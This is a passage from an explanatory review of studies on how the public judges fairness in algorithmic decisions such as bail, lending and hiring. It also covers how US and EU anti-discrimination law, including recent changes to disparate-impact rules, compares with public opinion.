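Surprisingly, people tolerated these employers, even though 90% of Nyarko and colleagues' respondents rejected a race-specific tool. This may be partly because Kuhn and Osaki gave a reason for each decision and didn't offer a race-blind alternative. Kuhn and Osaki also propose that many of their more tolerant respondents value an employer's right to decide whom to hire, which is irrelevant to a court. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. Better-educated workers rated decisions as fairer whatever the reason or the applicant's race, which is odd if they were weighing the details. The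 average ratings are therefore less trustworthy than the differences between scenarios.

### Which differences between groups count as unfair?

People who want a program to treat groups fairly still have to decide what should be equal. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed Mechanical Turk workers two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with each person's race, gender and true outcome, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. About a hundred workers judged crime predictions, and another hundred judged skin cancer predictions.

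Suppose that five of the ten people belong to group A, where three will reoffend, and five belong to group B, where one will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Flags two people, both correctly | Flags two people, one wrongly |
| Algorithm 2 | Flags four people, one wrongly | Flags nobody, missing one reoffender |

Both algorithms make one error in each group, so someone who compares only error rates can't tell them apart. But the first algorithm flags 40% of each group, while the second flags 80% of group A and nobody in group B. Anyone who favors *demographic parity*, the standard that equal shares of each group should be flagged, will call the second one more discriminatory.

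Each worker answered up to 20 questions like this. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers, to find which of four standards best matched that person's choices. Demographic parity was the best match for both crime and cancer, even when the screen showed the figures for the other standards. The researchers had expected people to prefer equal rates of wrong predictions for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

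One reason for caution is that demographic parity is the easiest standard to apply, since it requires only counting how many people each algorithm flags. Another is that the two algorithms in each question were always equally accurate overall, so nobody had to give up accuracy for parity, as people may have to in practice. In the example, an algorithm that made no mistakes would violate demographic parity, because it would flag three people in group A and one in group B.

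*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) used a different set-up and found a different favourite. It had 502 Mechanical Turk workers choose between two bail models, each fair in one way and unfair in another. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants, but its predictions were right 79% of the time for one group and 53% for the other. The second model was right 61% of the time for both groups but wrongly denied bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other.

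When the unequal rates put Black defendants at a disadvantage, 57% preferred the first model and 18% the second. The results were similar when white defendants were at a disadvantage. People also preferred equal rates of wrongful denial to equal chances of bail, but only when white defendants would otherwise be at a disadvantage. This preference is the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues' findings would suggest. In nine of the study's twelve versions, neither model was significantly more popular, and at least 24% of people preferred each one.

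Harrison and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because they displayed the models differently. How each study described errors probably mattered too. Harrison's respondents read about people "mistakenly denied bail", which draws attention to an injustice in a way that a row of coloured symbols does not.

In some versions of Harrison and colleagues' experiment, one model ignored race but treated the groups unequally, while the other used race and equalised accuracy, wrongful denials or chances of bail. Nyarko and colleagues describe the results as a general preference for ignoring race, but Harrison and colleagues found no significant preference in these versions. Each had about 40 participants, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected. Like Nyarko and colleagues' own experiment, the results still suggest that many people would accept the use of race in exchange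 for more equal treatment.

Respondents rarely thought of proxies. When a model didn't use race but still treated the groups differently, only about 6% of the written answers suggested that race or some other sensitive information must have influenced it. Most people seem to have assumed that race can't affect a model that doesn't use it. If respondents in the feature surveys thought the same way, few would have objected to neighbourhood data because of its connection with race.

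### Differences that people think are justified

People may also tolerate a difference between groups if they think there is a good reason for it. One possible reason is a difference in *base rates*, meaning how common the outcome is in each group. If a disease is more common in one group, an accurate program will diagnose it more often in that group.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described to respondents a program that detects cancer in patients from "Race A" and "Race B". Base rates are hard to explain to non-experts, so respondents instead learned how accurate a program was when its developers trained it on one race alone, such as 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. They then rated three final programs: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

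When respondents had no information about separate programs, or when those programs were equally accurate, they preferred a final program that was equally accurate for both races. But when the separate programs differed in accuracy, respondents gave the highest average rating to the final program that preserved the difference. This is strange, because the equally accurate program would detect cancer better in Race B without doing worse for Race A. Perhaps respondents didn't believe such a program was possible, or preferred the option that matched the numbers they had just seen.

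The amount of training data also affected their answers. They most clearly favoured preserving the difference when the race with lower accuracy had more data, since a lack of data couldn't then explain the program's worse performance.

These results come from 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning. Tong and colleagues excluded many others who gave inconsistent or hasty answers. The program that preserved the difference did better than the first option, but mostly by margins too small to be statistically significant. The study gives stronger support to the claim that background information can change which program seems fair than to the claim that the public prefers unequal accuracy.

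### Seeing a defendant's race without seeing a pattern

Showing people someone's race isn't enough for them to notice discrimination. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 14 pairs of real defendants to 234 Americans with degrees. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a program had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Some respondents saw only the records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

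Respondents called the different ratings fair 54% of the time when they saw only the records. That figure was 56% when they also saw race, 54% when they also saw sex and 58% when they also saw age, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues asked which information a program should use, 6% chose race and 17.5% chose sex, compared with 35.5% for age and 91.5% for criminal history.

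These two results are compatible. A respondent who thinks race should be irrelevant can ignore it when comparing two defendants, and several wrote that they did. People also can't tell from one pair of defendants whether a program is harsher on one race in general, because that requires figures for whole groups.

People don't always call a difference between groups discrimination. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), people reviewed cases in which AI agents playing characters from different groups made different choices. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their comments on differences by race, but only 7% of those on gender identity. They often found non-binary characters' choices believable, for example because a non-binary person might feel safer in their own car. Larger racial differences didn't consistently get higher priority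 for further review.

### What each question can reveal

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies and the surveys of features comes from what respondents had in front of them.

| Study | What people judged | What they had little chance to express |
|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, main bail survey | Ten features, none a protected trait | How strongly they object to the use of race |
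| Nyarko and colleagues | A blind tool against one that uses race or gender | Objections to other features |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Predictions for people of known race and gender | Objections to any feature, or to low accuracy |
| Lima and colleagues | Which groups a program favours | Objections to the features it uses |

Survey respondents who are asked whether school grades are relevant will talk about relevance, while those who are shown two groups and asked which algorithm is more discriminatory will compare the groups. Both answers are sincere, but a concern that dominates the answers to one of these questions would not necessarily dominate in an open choice.

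Harrison and colleagues came closest to observing both concerns in the same people, because they asked separately whether each model was biased and whether it was fair. Respondents almost never called a model fair if they thought it was biased, but 39% rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. Equal treatment of the groups was not enough for one of them, who found a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group but complained that this was still "a high error rate".

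People can object both to discrimination and to other faults in a program, but we don't yet know how much weight they give to each. Kiviat's respondents rated the same lender's use of race and of grocery purchases, but her scale couldn't show which they objected to more strongly. The experiments on race and gender didn't vary whether a program used intrusive or irrelevant information.

Researchers could measure how much people care about racial gaps, relative to what information a program uses, by making them trade one against the other. Suppose one bail program uses school grades and wrongly detains Black defendants 5 percentage points more often than white ones, while a second ignores grades but has a gap of 10 points. Someone who chooses the second accepts a larger racial gap to keep grades out. Researchers could vary the gap to find the point at which each respondent switches, then repeat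 the exercise with groceries, friends' arrest records or race itself in place of grades.

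## How much do people disagree, and what weight can the surveys bear?

An average rating of 4 on a seven-point scale can come from a public that has no strong feelings or from one that is evenly divided. It can also depend on who answered and how the researchers asked the question. The strength of the evidence that public concern goes beyond discrimination therefore depends on the surveys' samples and methods.

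### Politics and experience

In the 2022 bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, fairness ratings rose by about 0.24 points with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative". That figure is an average over eight features, and politics matters more for some of them than for others. The table also compares people who had attended a bail hearing with everyone else, holding politics, age, education and other characteristics fixed.

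| Feature | Change per step towards "very conservative" | Difference if the person had attended a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile misdemeanours | +0.41 | −0.70 |
| Juvenile felonies | +0.35 | −0.82 |
| Age | +0.22 | No clear difference |
| Adult prior offences | +0.21 | No clear difference |
| Description of the charge | +0.21 | No clear difference |
| Degree of the charge | +0.21 | No clear difference |
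| Race | +0.19 | No clear difference |
| Gender | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People divide most over juvenile records. Very conservative respondents rate the use of juvenile misdemeanours about 1.6 points fairer than very liberal ones, a gap large enough to move a rating from the unfair side of the scale to the fair side. For young non-white women with no degree and no experience of the courts, the fitted model predicts a rating of 3.4 if they are very liberal and 5.0 if they are very conservative.

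Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that conservatives more often explain crime by personal responsibility and liberals by social circumstances. A current charge or an adult record may bear so clearly on what a defendant deserves that politics makes little difference, whereas people can disagree about how much to blame a teenager. Another explanation for the small political differences over race and gender is that respondents rated both so near the bottom of the scale that liberals could hardly go lower.

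The roughly 48 respondents who had attended a bail hearing were much more opposed than others to using juvenile records. They may have learned at the hearing that courts often keep such records confidential, or they may have been defendants themselves. The researchers didn't ask, to avoid prying. This result needs to be replicated, because the researchers estimated 80 relationships between respondents' characteristics and their views of features, and about four would look significant by chance.

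Other characteristics mattered less. Women were no harsher than others about the use of gender, nor were non-white people about race or young people about age. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Albach and Wright tested 4,536 relationships between demographics and ratings in their six-domain study and found only 21 significant ones.

People across the political spectrum rank the features in nearly the same order, so the surveys are a better guide to which features people like least than to which ones the public would rule out.

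Disagreement about how programs should treat groups has a different source. Lima and colleagues found that both liberals and conservatives approved of programs that treat everyone equally and condemned those that favour the historically privileged. They disagreed about programs that favour the historically marginalised, which the researchers attribute to differing beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. The descriptions didn't name any group, so two respondents who disagreed may have been thinking of different groups.

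### Evidence from other countries

Most of this evidence is American. Of the 39 studies in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 23 took place in the United States, five in other Western democracies, and one each in South Korea and China. The rest covered several countries or didn't report a location. The German panel members who complained about incomplete data and the Dutch customers who objected to house numbers show that people outside the United States also have concerns besides discrimination. But those surveys used different questions from the American ones, so they can't show whether such concerns are stronger in one country than another.

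Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States, though about group criteria rather than features. They asked which of four standards best suited decisions about hiring, an art prize and an employee award.

Suppose 100 men apply for a job, of whom 40 are qualified, and 50 women apply, of whom 10 are qualified. An employer can hire equal numbers of men and women, such as ten of each, or equal shares of each group's applicants, such as 20 men and 10 women. Under *equal opportunity*, qualified men and women have the same chance of being hired, so the employer might hire 20 of the qualified men and 5 of the qualified women. The strictest option, *equalised odds*, also requires unqualified men and women to have the same chance as each other.

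The most popular choice was equal numbers in France, equalised odds in China, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Country mattered more than gender or religion. However, Sasaki and colleagues analysed only people who got at least four of eight comprehension questions right, which left 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. If each question had four options, about 11% of people who guessed throughout would pass, so perhaps a hundred of the 241 French respondents passed by guessing. Equal numbers is also the easiest standard to understand, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain its popularity in France.

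Only 30% to 40% of people in each country chose the same standard for all three decisions. This probably means that many people have no settled view about group criteria, and that a survey in one country is poor evidence about another.

### Does talking it over produce agreement?

People might agree more if they heard each other's reasons. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) had 90 Mechanical Turk workers decide which of eleven features a program should use to predict reoffending. A third worked alone and the rest in groups of three, half of which had a leader. For each feature, a chatbot showed them a graph of how it relates to reoffending, and they voted privately on whether it was likely to introduce unwanted bias and should be removed. Groups then discussed the feature and voted again if their first vote was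 split.

Of the 74 split votes, 30 (41%) ended in agreement. In 25 of these, the majority persuaded the third person, and in five, one person persuaded the other two. In another 35 (47%), the group stayed split with the same majority. In the remaining nine, the majority switched to the other side, but the group still did not agree.

Some of the persuasion rested on facts. One participant pointed out that drunk driving is a felony in some states and a misdemeanour in others, so two people who did the same thing could get different scores. The others then turned against using the degree of the charge. But nobody voted twice without a discussion in between, so some people might have changed their votes without one. Groups with a leader changed 30% of their votes, against 15% in groups without one. In the groups with a leader, women changed 40% of their votes and men 19%. Although the votes were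 private, this looks as much like social pressure as persuasion by argument.

Van Berkel and colleagues included two invented graphs to check that participants were paying attention. The graphs showed that left-handed and tall defendants reoffend more. Most participants still rejected both features, and only 13% of votes favoured keeping handedness. Someone who cared only about accuracy and believed the graphs would have kept both features. Participants' objections to them can hardly concern a protected group, although they may just have disbelieved the graphs.

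Graphs could also make people more permissive. In the groups, a majority voted to exclude race, but there was no such majority among people who worked alone. One participant wrote, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment with 80 people, in which some saw a scatterplot of the data and others a written summary. For a loan program, the paper's statistical model implies that the written summary more than halved the odds that someone would include the applicant's age and roughly doubled the odds that they would include the size of the loan. Several participants found the scatterplots hard to read, so confusion may explain part of the effect. Still, the format changed the apparent gap between a protected trait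 and an ordinary financial fact.

### Which way do the survey methods lean?

Online crowdworkers are younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. In the 2022 bail survey, 51% were liberal, compared with 33% of the public. Because liberals rate most features as less fair, such samples overstate how many unprotected features the public rejects. The error is probably modest, since a sample that was half a step too liberal would lower ratings by only about 0.12 points. Kiviat also found wide rejection of grocery and web data in results weighted to represent American adults.

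The cases are also hypothetical. Respondents lose nothing by saying that a lender shouldn't look at grocery purchases, but a careful shopper applying for a real loan might miss out on a lower interest rate if the lender ignored them. Van Berkel and colleagues describe an experiment in which crowdworkers thought an algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour, even if it was severely biased against certain groups. People who benefit from an algorithm may therefore tolerate both discrimination and the use of intrusive data more than surveys suggest, while people it turns down may tolerate them less. The surveys could therefore overstate or understate how far public concerns extend beyond discrimination.

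*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to measure how far stated preferences differ from real ones. A thousand crowdworkers would transcribe handwriting and then vote on how to share bonuses. Half would cast real votes and the other half hypothetical ones. The paper describes the design but reports no results. A similar experiment on features could offer people a real discount in return for their shopping data.

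Rating one feature at a time probably exaggerates concern about unprotected features. People asked only about school grades may imagine a judge detaining someone over bad grades, when the program might give grades very little weight. One participant in the 2021 experiment complained that "hyperfocusing on just one aspect" meant missing the whole picture, and another might have judged some features differently after learning what else the program used. But people who don't mind a lender knowing any one of fifty facts may object to its knowing all fifty, and single-feature questions don't measure that objection.

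Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. When they are asked whether they agree that "it is fair to use this information", this habit inflates acceptance of every feature, so more people may object to unprotected features than the ratings suggest.

But the same habit of agreeing can also hide concern about discrimination when the responses are analyzed by regression. An agreeable respondent will say both that a feature is fair and that using it can harm protected groups. Enough such respondents would mask a tendency among everyone else to call harmful features unfair. This is another reason not to read much into the weak effect of disparity in the 2018 bail survey.

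Few respondents know how a model combines features, and Harrison and colleagues' participants rarely thought of proxies. This supports the claim that people who object to a possible proxy are concerned about something other than discrimination. But it also means the surveys understate how much people would worry about discrimination if they knew more, which makes their other concerns look larger by comparison.

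None of these biases could plausibly explain the wider concerns entirely. People volunteer these concerns in open-ended answers, and they reject features such as handedness that have no obvious link to a protected group. But the biases do make the surveys too unreliable to estimate what share of the public rejects a given feature, or to conclude that discrimination is a minor part of what people care about.

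### Rating a whole program

Researchers could avoid the problem of judging features in isolation by asking people to judge entire programs, as Harrison and colleagues did with pairs of bail models. But a recent experiment shows that these judgements can go badly wrong.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a program that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, it is right 93.7% of the time, though a program that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

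The researchers showed 83 people the program's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who developed the program. Another group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All the extra material was true, and none of it revealed how the program worked.

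People who saw everything followed the program's predictions 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. People in both groups that saw extra material were also more likely to call the program fair. Racial fairness was the only one of four fairness questions on which the groups differed significantly, with the average rising from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The effect on trust is therefore better established than the effect on fairness ratings. No participant worked out exactly what the program was doing.

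These people didn't approve of judging candidates by race. They saw charts of grades and test scores and apparently assumed the program used them. How people rate a whole program therefore depends on whether they can tell what it does, and a favourable rating may reflect a misunderstanding. A question about a single feature avoids this problem by telling respondents what the program uses, although they may still not realise what that feature stands in for.

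Better explanations would help, but no single format will expose every fault. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) report in *Explaining Models* that one style of explanation may be better at revealing unfairness in a model as a whole, and another at revealing unfairness in a particular case. People's existing views also affect how they react to each style.

### Should public judgements carry moral weight?

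Even a perfect survey showing that 70% of people think it unfair for a bail program to use school grades would not settle whether the court should stop using them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues present their 2018 survey as a description of what people think, in contrast to earlier work that prescribed how decisions should be made. Srivastava and colleagues go further and argue that the most appropriate standard of fairness in a given setting is the one that matches people's own idea of fairness.

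One argument for giving the public a say is legitimacy. A court that detains a defendant acts in the public's name, and technical expertise can't settle whether juvenile records should count against an adult. If the public doesn't decide, the developer may decide instead, based on their own values. This argument is strongest for courts and welfare offices, which people can't avoid, and weaker for a shop with competitors nearby.

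People also know things that developers don't. The crowdworker who knew how states classify drunk driving found a real fault in a feature, and Kiviat's respondents could explain why a responsible person might move house five times. Their judgements are therefore useful evidence, but only on matters they know about.

A third consideration is acceptance. Van Berkel and colleagues use the majority vote to measure what is socially acceptable, though they note that the majority can be wrong. They expect people to accept an algorithm more readily if the public helped shape it. But acceptance is worth having only if people understand what they are accepting. Correll and colleagues increased people's trust in an indefensible program by showing them a few irrelevant charts.

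Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, replies that Srivastava and colleagues assume, without saying so, that people are good judges of fairness and share one idea of it. Both assumptions are doubtful. Americans have argued for decades about whether affirmative action corrects unfairness or creates it. Majorities can also be prejudiced, and a rule based on their views will then be prejudiced too. Kuhn and Osaki's respondents were, on average, fairly tolerant of employers who rejected applicants by race and had statistics to support doing so.

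Firms can also influence opinion without lying, by choosing what to show people. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes opinions about AI as typically shaped by media and political narratives, and warns against conflating normative aims with empirical findings. That warning is similar to David Hume's point that no statement about what *is* the case implies by itself what *ought* to be. The legitimacy argument can answer Hume's point because it supplies a moral premise, that people should have a say in the rules that govern them. It has more trouble with opinions shaped by prejudice or manipulation.

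Defenders of public input can answer that informed deliberation, rather than a snap poll, should guide policy. Citizens could spend several days hearing from defendants, victims, statisticians and lawyers before they vote. This would correct many factual mistakes, including ignorance of proxies. It would not guarantee agreement, since nearly half of the split votes in van Berkel and colleagues' study did not change. It would also give influence to whoever picks the speakers. In the 2021 presentation study, an hour-long lecture and discussion changed computer science students' views about algorithmic fairness, but such a change is encouraging only if the lecture was accurate.

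Cooper suggests that the choice of a fairness standard should depend more on the community it affects most. Those people suffer most from mistakes and often know the system best, as the answers of people who had attended bail hearings may illustrate. But Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that it isn't clear when experience makes people better informed rather than biased. It can also be hard to decide whom to count, since a bail decision greatly affects both defendants and victims, who may disagree about the use of juvenile records. Giving those affected extra weight makes most sense where they are likely to be outvoted, as a small minority is in any national survey.

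Another safeguard is to let the public add protections but not remove them, so that a majority could forbid the use of grocery data but couldn't authorise discrimination. This blocks the worst outcomes, but forbidding a feature can also hurt people. For example, most of Nyarko and colleagues' respondents wanted a bail tool to ignore race until they read that doing so could make the tool overstate the danger posed by Black defendants.

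How much weight an objection deserves also depends on the reason behind it. If people object to jailing someone based on school grades because they believe that grades don't predict reoffending, a court should check whether that is true, however large the majority. If they know that grades predict reoffending and still think it wrong to use them this way, more data won't resolve their objection, and the case for deferring to the public is much stronger. We can't tell from most of the surveys which reason people have.

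## Does anti-discrimination law match what the public agrees on?

In the 2018 bail survey, people agreed surprisingly little about some of the features that most of them rejected. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that society may still be forming a view on features such as school grades, whereas it already broadly agrees that race and gender should not be used and has written that into law. They did not test this explanation.

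If they are right, discrimination law reflects the moral questions that the public has settled, and objections to using grocery data may become law once enough people share them. This requires that people agreed before the law was made, that the law's list matches what they agree on now, and that the law is fairly stable.

So far, people show little sign of coming to agree about other features. When Albach repeated the bail survey about two years later, people agreed no more about education than before. They agreed somewhat more about the records of friends and family, but the sample was so small that this could be chance.

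### Did agreement come before the law?

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Opinion on race had shifted before the act passed. In 1944, 45% of white Americans told the National Opinion Research Center that Black people should have as good a chance as white people to get any kind of job, and by 1963, 85% did. In October 1964, three months after the act became law, Gallup found that 58% of Americans approved of it and 31% disapproved.

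But many people who accepted the principle did not want the federal government to enforce it. In a 1964 University of Michigan election survey, only 38% of white Americans said the government should see to it that Black people got fair treatment in jobs.

There was no comparable agreement about sex. Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill, proposed adding the word "sex" two days before the House passed it, and historians still disagree about whether he wanted to help women or defeat the bill. In the 1977 General Social Survey, about two-thirds of Americans agreed that it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman takes care of the home and family. A person can believe that and still oppose sex discrimination in hiring, but the result gives little reason to think there was a broad consensus against such discrimination 13 years earlier.

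Anti-discrimination law has sometimes changed well before public opinion and sometimes well after it. The Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and a year later only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people. Most Americans did not approve until the 1990s. By contrast, 56% of Americans thought in 1977 that gay people should have equal job opportunities, and 89% thought so in 2008. Yet federal law did not clearly protect gay employees in every state until 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination.

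The sociologist Paul Burstein argued in *Discrimination, Jobs, and Politics* (1985) that Congress passed equal employment laws largely because public opinion had changed. But law can also influence public opinion. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. After the ruling, respondents thought other Americans had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, but the respondents' own views had not changed. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose after the Supreme Court's ruling in states that allowed it only because of that ruling.

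This makes recent surveys about algorithms harder to interpret. Most respondents have spent their whole adult lives under laws against race and sex discrimination, and some may object to the use of race partly because they know it is illegal. They can't have learned from the law to object to the use of grocery data. So if people agree more about race than about grocery data, the law may have caused some of that extra agreement.

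### Lists that differ and grow

American law has no single list of protected traits. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers only race, colour and national origin (Department of Justice, 2025). The Fair Housing Act now also covers religion, sex, disability and "familial status", according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives. For employment, the EEOC enforces separate statutes on age, disability, genetic information and pregnancy.

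| Law | Where it applies | Traits it names |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, Title VI (1964) | Programmes that receive federal money | Race, colour, national origin |
| Civil Rights Act, Title VII (1964) | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employment | Age, for people aged 40 or over |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Housing | Race, colour, religion, national origin; sex since 1974; disability and familial status since 1988 |
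| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Credit | Sex, marital status; race, colour, religion, national origin, age and public assistance since 1976 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employment, public services, businesses open to the public | Disability |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (2008) | Employment, health insurance | Genetic information |

The credit act shows that a law's list of protected traits can depend on what prompted the law. Congress passed it because lenders were turning down women or demanding their husbands' signatures, and did not add race until two years later. For employment, Congress passed a law on pregnancy in 1978 that overrode a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that excluding pregnancy from an employer's disability benefits was not sex discrimination. The law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten* explains that another act, signed in 2022, goes beyond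 non-discrimination by requiring employers to make reasonable accommodations for pregnant workers.

Genetic information fits the consensus theory best. The House passed the 2008 act by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate by 95 to 0, before most employers or insurers had any genetic data to misuse. But the act doesn't cover life insurance, which is hard to explain by public agreement.

Public opinion today differs from these statutes on which information decision-makers may use. Albach's respondents agreed little about whether a lender may use age, which the credit act lists. Kiviat's respondents rejected the use of grocery purchases about as widely as the use of race.

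American courts and the public agree more closely on how serious it is to use race, sex and age than on which other traits to protect. The courts apply their strictest constitutional test when a government body treats people differently by race, a weaker one for sex and the weakest for age. Nguyen and colleagues' respondents ranked the traits in the same order. They were least willing to let a bail program use race and most willing to let it use age, with sex in between.

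### Closed and open lists

The American statutes in the table have *closed lists*. A court can interpret the word "sex" broadly, as the Supreme Court did in 2020, but it can't add school grades. An *open list* gives examples and leaves room for more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights names sex, race, language, religion, property, birth and several other grounds, and ends with "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence and the length of a prisoner's sentence as statuses of this kind.

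An open list could cover some practices that survey respondents dislike. Dutch drivers who pay more because their house number includes a letter might argue that their address is a status. But Article 14 binds governments rather than insurers, although governments sometimes have a duty to protect people from discrimination by private firms. It also applies only to matters connected with another Convention right, such as property or private life. And a government can defend a difference in treatment by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The court requires especially weighty reasons for treating people differently on some grounds, including race and sex, but usually not for doing so based on where they live.

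Opening the list therefore gives judges, rather than the public, more say over which traits count. The court looks for a "European consensus" when it decides how much freedom to leave a government, but it mostly counts the countries that have a particular law rather than measuring public opinion. An open list also makes it harder for firms to know in advance what they may do, which is one reason a legislature might prefer a closed one.

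### Sex in insurance prices

Men and women have different accident rates and life expectancies, so insurers have a financial reason to charge them different prices. A 2004 EU directive banned this, but let countries make exceptions if sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and accurate statistics supported its use. Belgium made such an exception for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged it.

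In March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that an exception with no end date would defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment for men and women. The court did not find that the statistics were wrong. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised it, argued that insurers were using sex as an easy substitute for habits and circumstances that were harder to measure. She also asked whether anyone would accept health insurers setting prices by skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it. Neither the court nor Kokott relied on opinion polls.

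In the United States, the legality of sex-based pricing depends on the state and on whether an employer or an insurer is doing it. Many states let car insurers price by sex, while California, Massachusetts and a few others forbid it. Montana banned sex-based pricing for all insurance in 1985 and lifted the ban in 2021. Employers can't charge women more for a pension on the grounds that women live longer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this violates Title VII, even though women as a group do live longer. An insurer that sells an annuity directly to a woman can usually still use sex-based life tables to price it.

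Public opinion varies much less than these rules. On average, both Kiviat's American respondents and the Dutch respondents thought it unfair for car insurers to use a driver's sex. American opinion here is closer to EU law than to the law of most American states. The agreement between the two groups suggests that people don't simply approve of whatever is legal where they live.

### American disparate-impact law since April 2025

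Disparate impact entered American employment law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

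Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would cause less disparity.

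On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's stated reason was that such liability all but forces businesses to consider race to avoid being sued.

Agencies acted first on Title VI, which applies to recipients of federal money such as schools, hospitals and transport authorities. In December 2025, the Department of Justice deleted the parts of its Title VI rules that covered unintended effects. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and the Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* that regulators had used the standard in schools mainly to examine discipline, because Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled. The health department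 has also issued a final rule, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new credit rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It removed the "effects test" for disparate impact, which dated from 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the change. In August, the Federal Trade Commission said it too would stop bringing disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's argument that such cases exceed its authority.

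The housing department has moved more slowly. In January, HUD (2026) proposed to withdraw its rules on discriminatory effects and leave interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts. It later also proposed to change its Title VI rules.

### What the Justice Department now thinks *Griggs* requires

The most detailed legal argument for the new policy is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises the executive branch. The office concluded on 9 June that the EEOC's 1978 hiring guidelines are unconstitutional.

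Its central example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city feared a disparate-impact claim if it used the results, so it discarded them, and the candidates who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel takes this as proof that the mere threat of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race.

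It therefore reads Title VII as a way to catch hidden intentional discrimination. Under this view, tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. That standard is much easier to meet than the validation the 1978 guidelines call for. Duke Power might have met it, since it is easy to think of a plausible reason to want employees with a diploma.

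The opinion is weak on the text of the 1991 act, which lets a worker win by proving effects and does not mention intent. The office responds that the Constitution requires a narrower reading. It cites a June 2026 Supreme Court order about a conflict with "our colorblind Constitution". But that order came in *Allen v. Milligan*, a dispute over voting districts, and the office inserted the references to disparate impact and Title VII in brackets. The court has not overruled *Griggs*.

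Checking results by race also probably does not always lead to decisions based on race. Nachbar argues that the law treats the decision to reject an algorithm differently from the decision about what replaces it. A lender that finds a large racial gap could drop its program and build a better one without using race to pick borrowers. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably still object if the lender's purpose was to change the racial balance, because it regards even neutral steps taken for that purpose as intentional discrimination.

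### Who can still sue?

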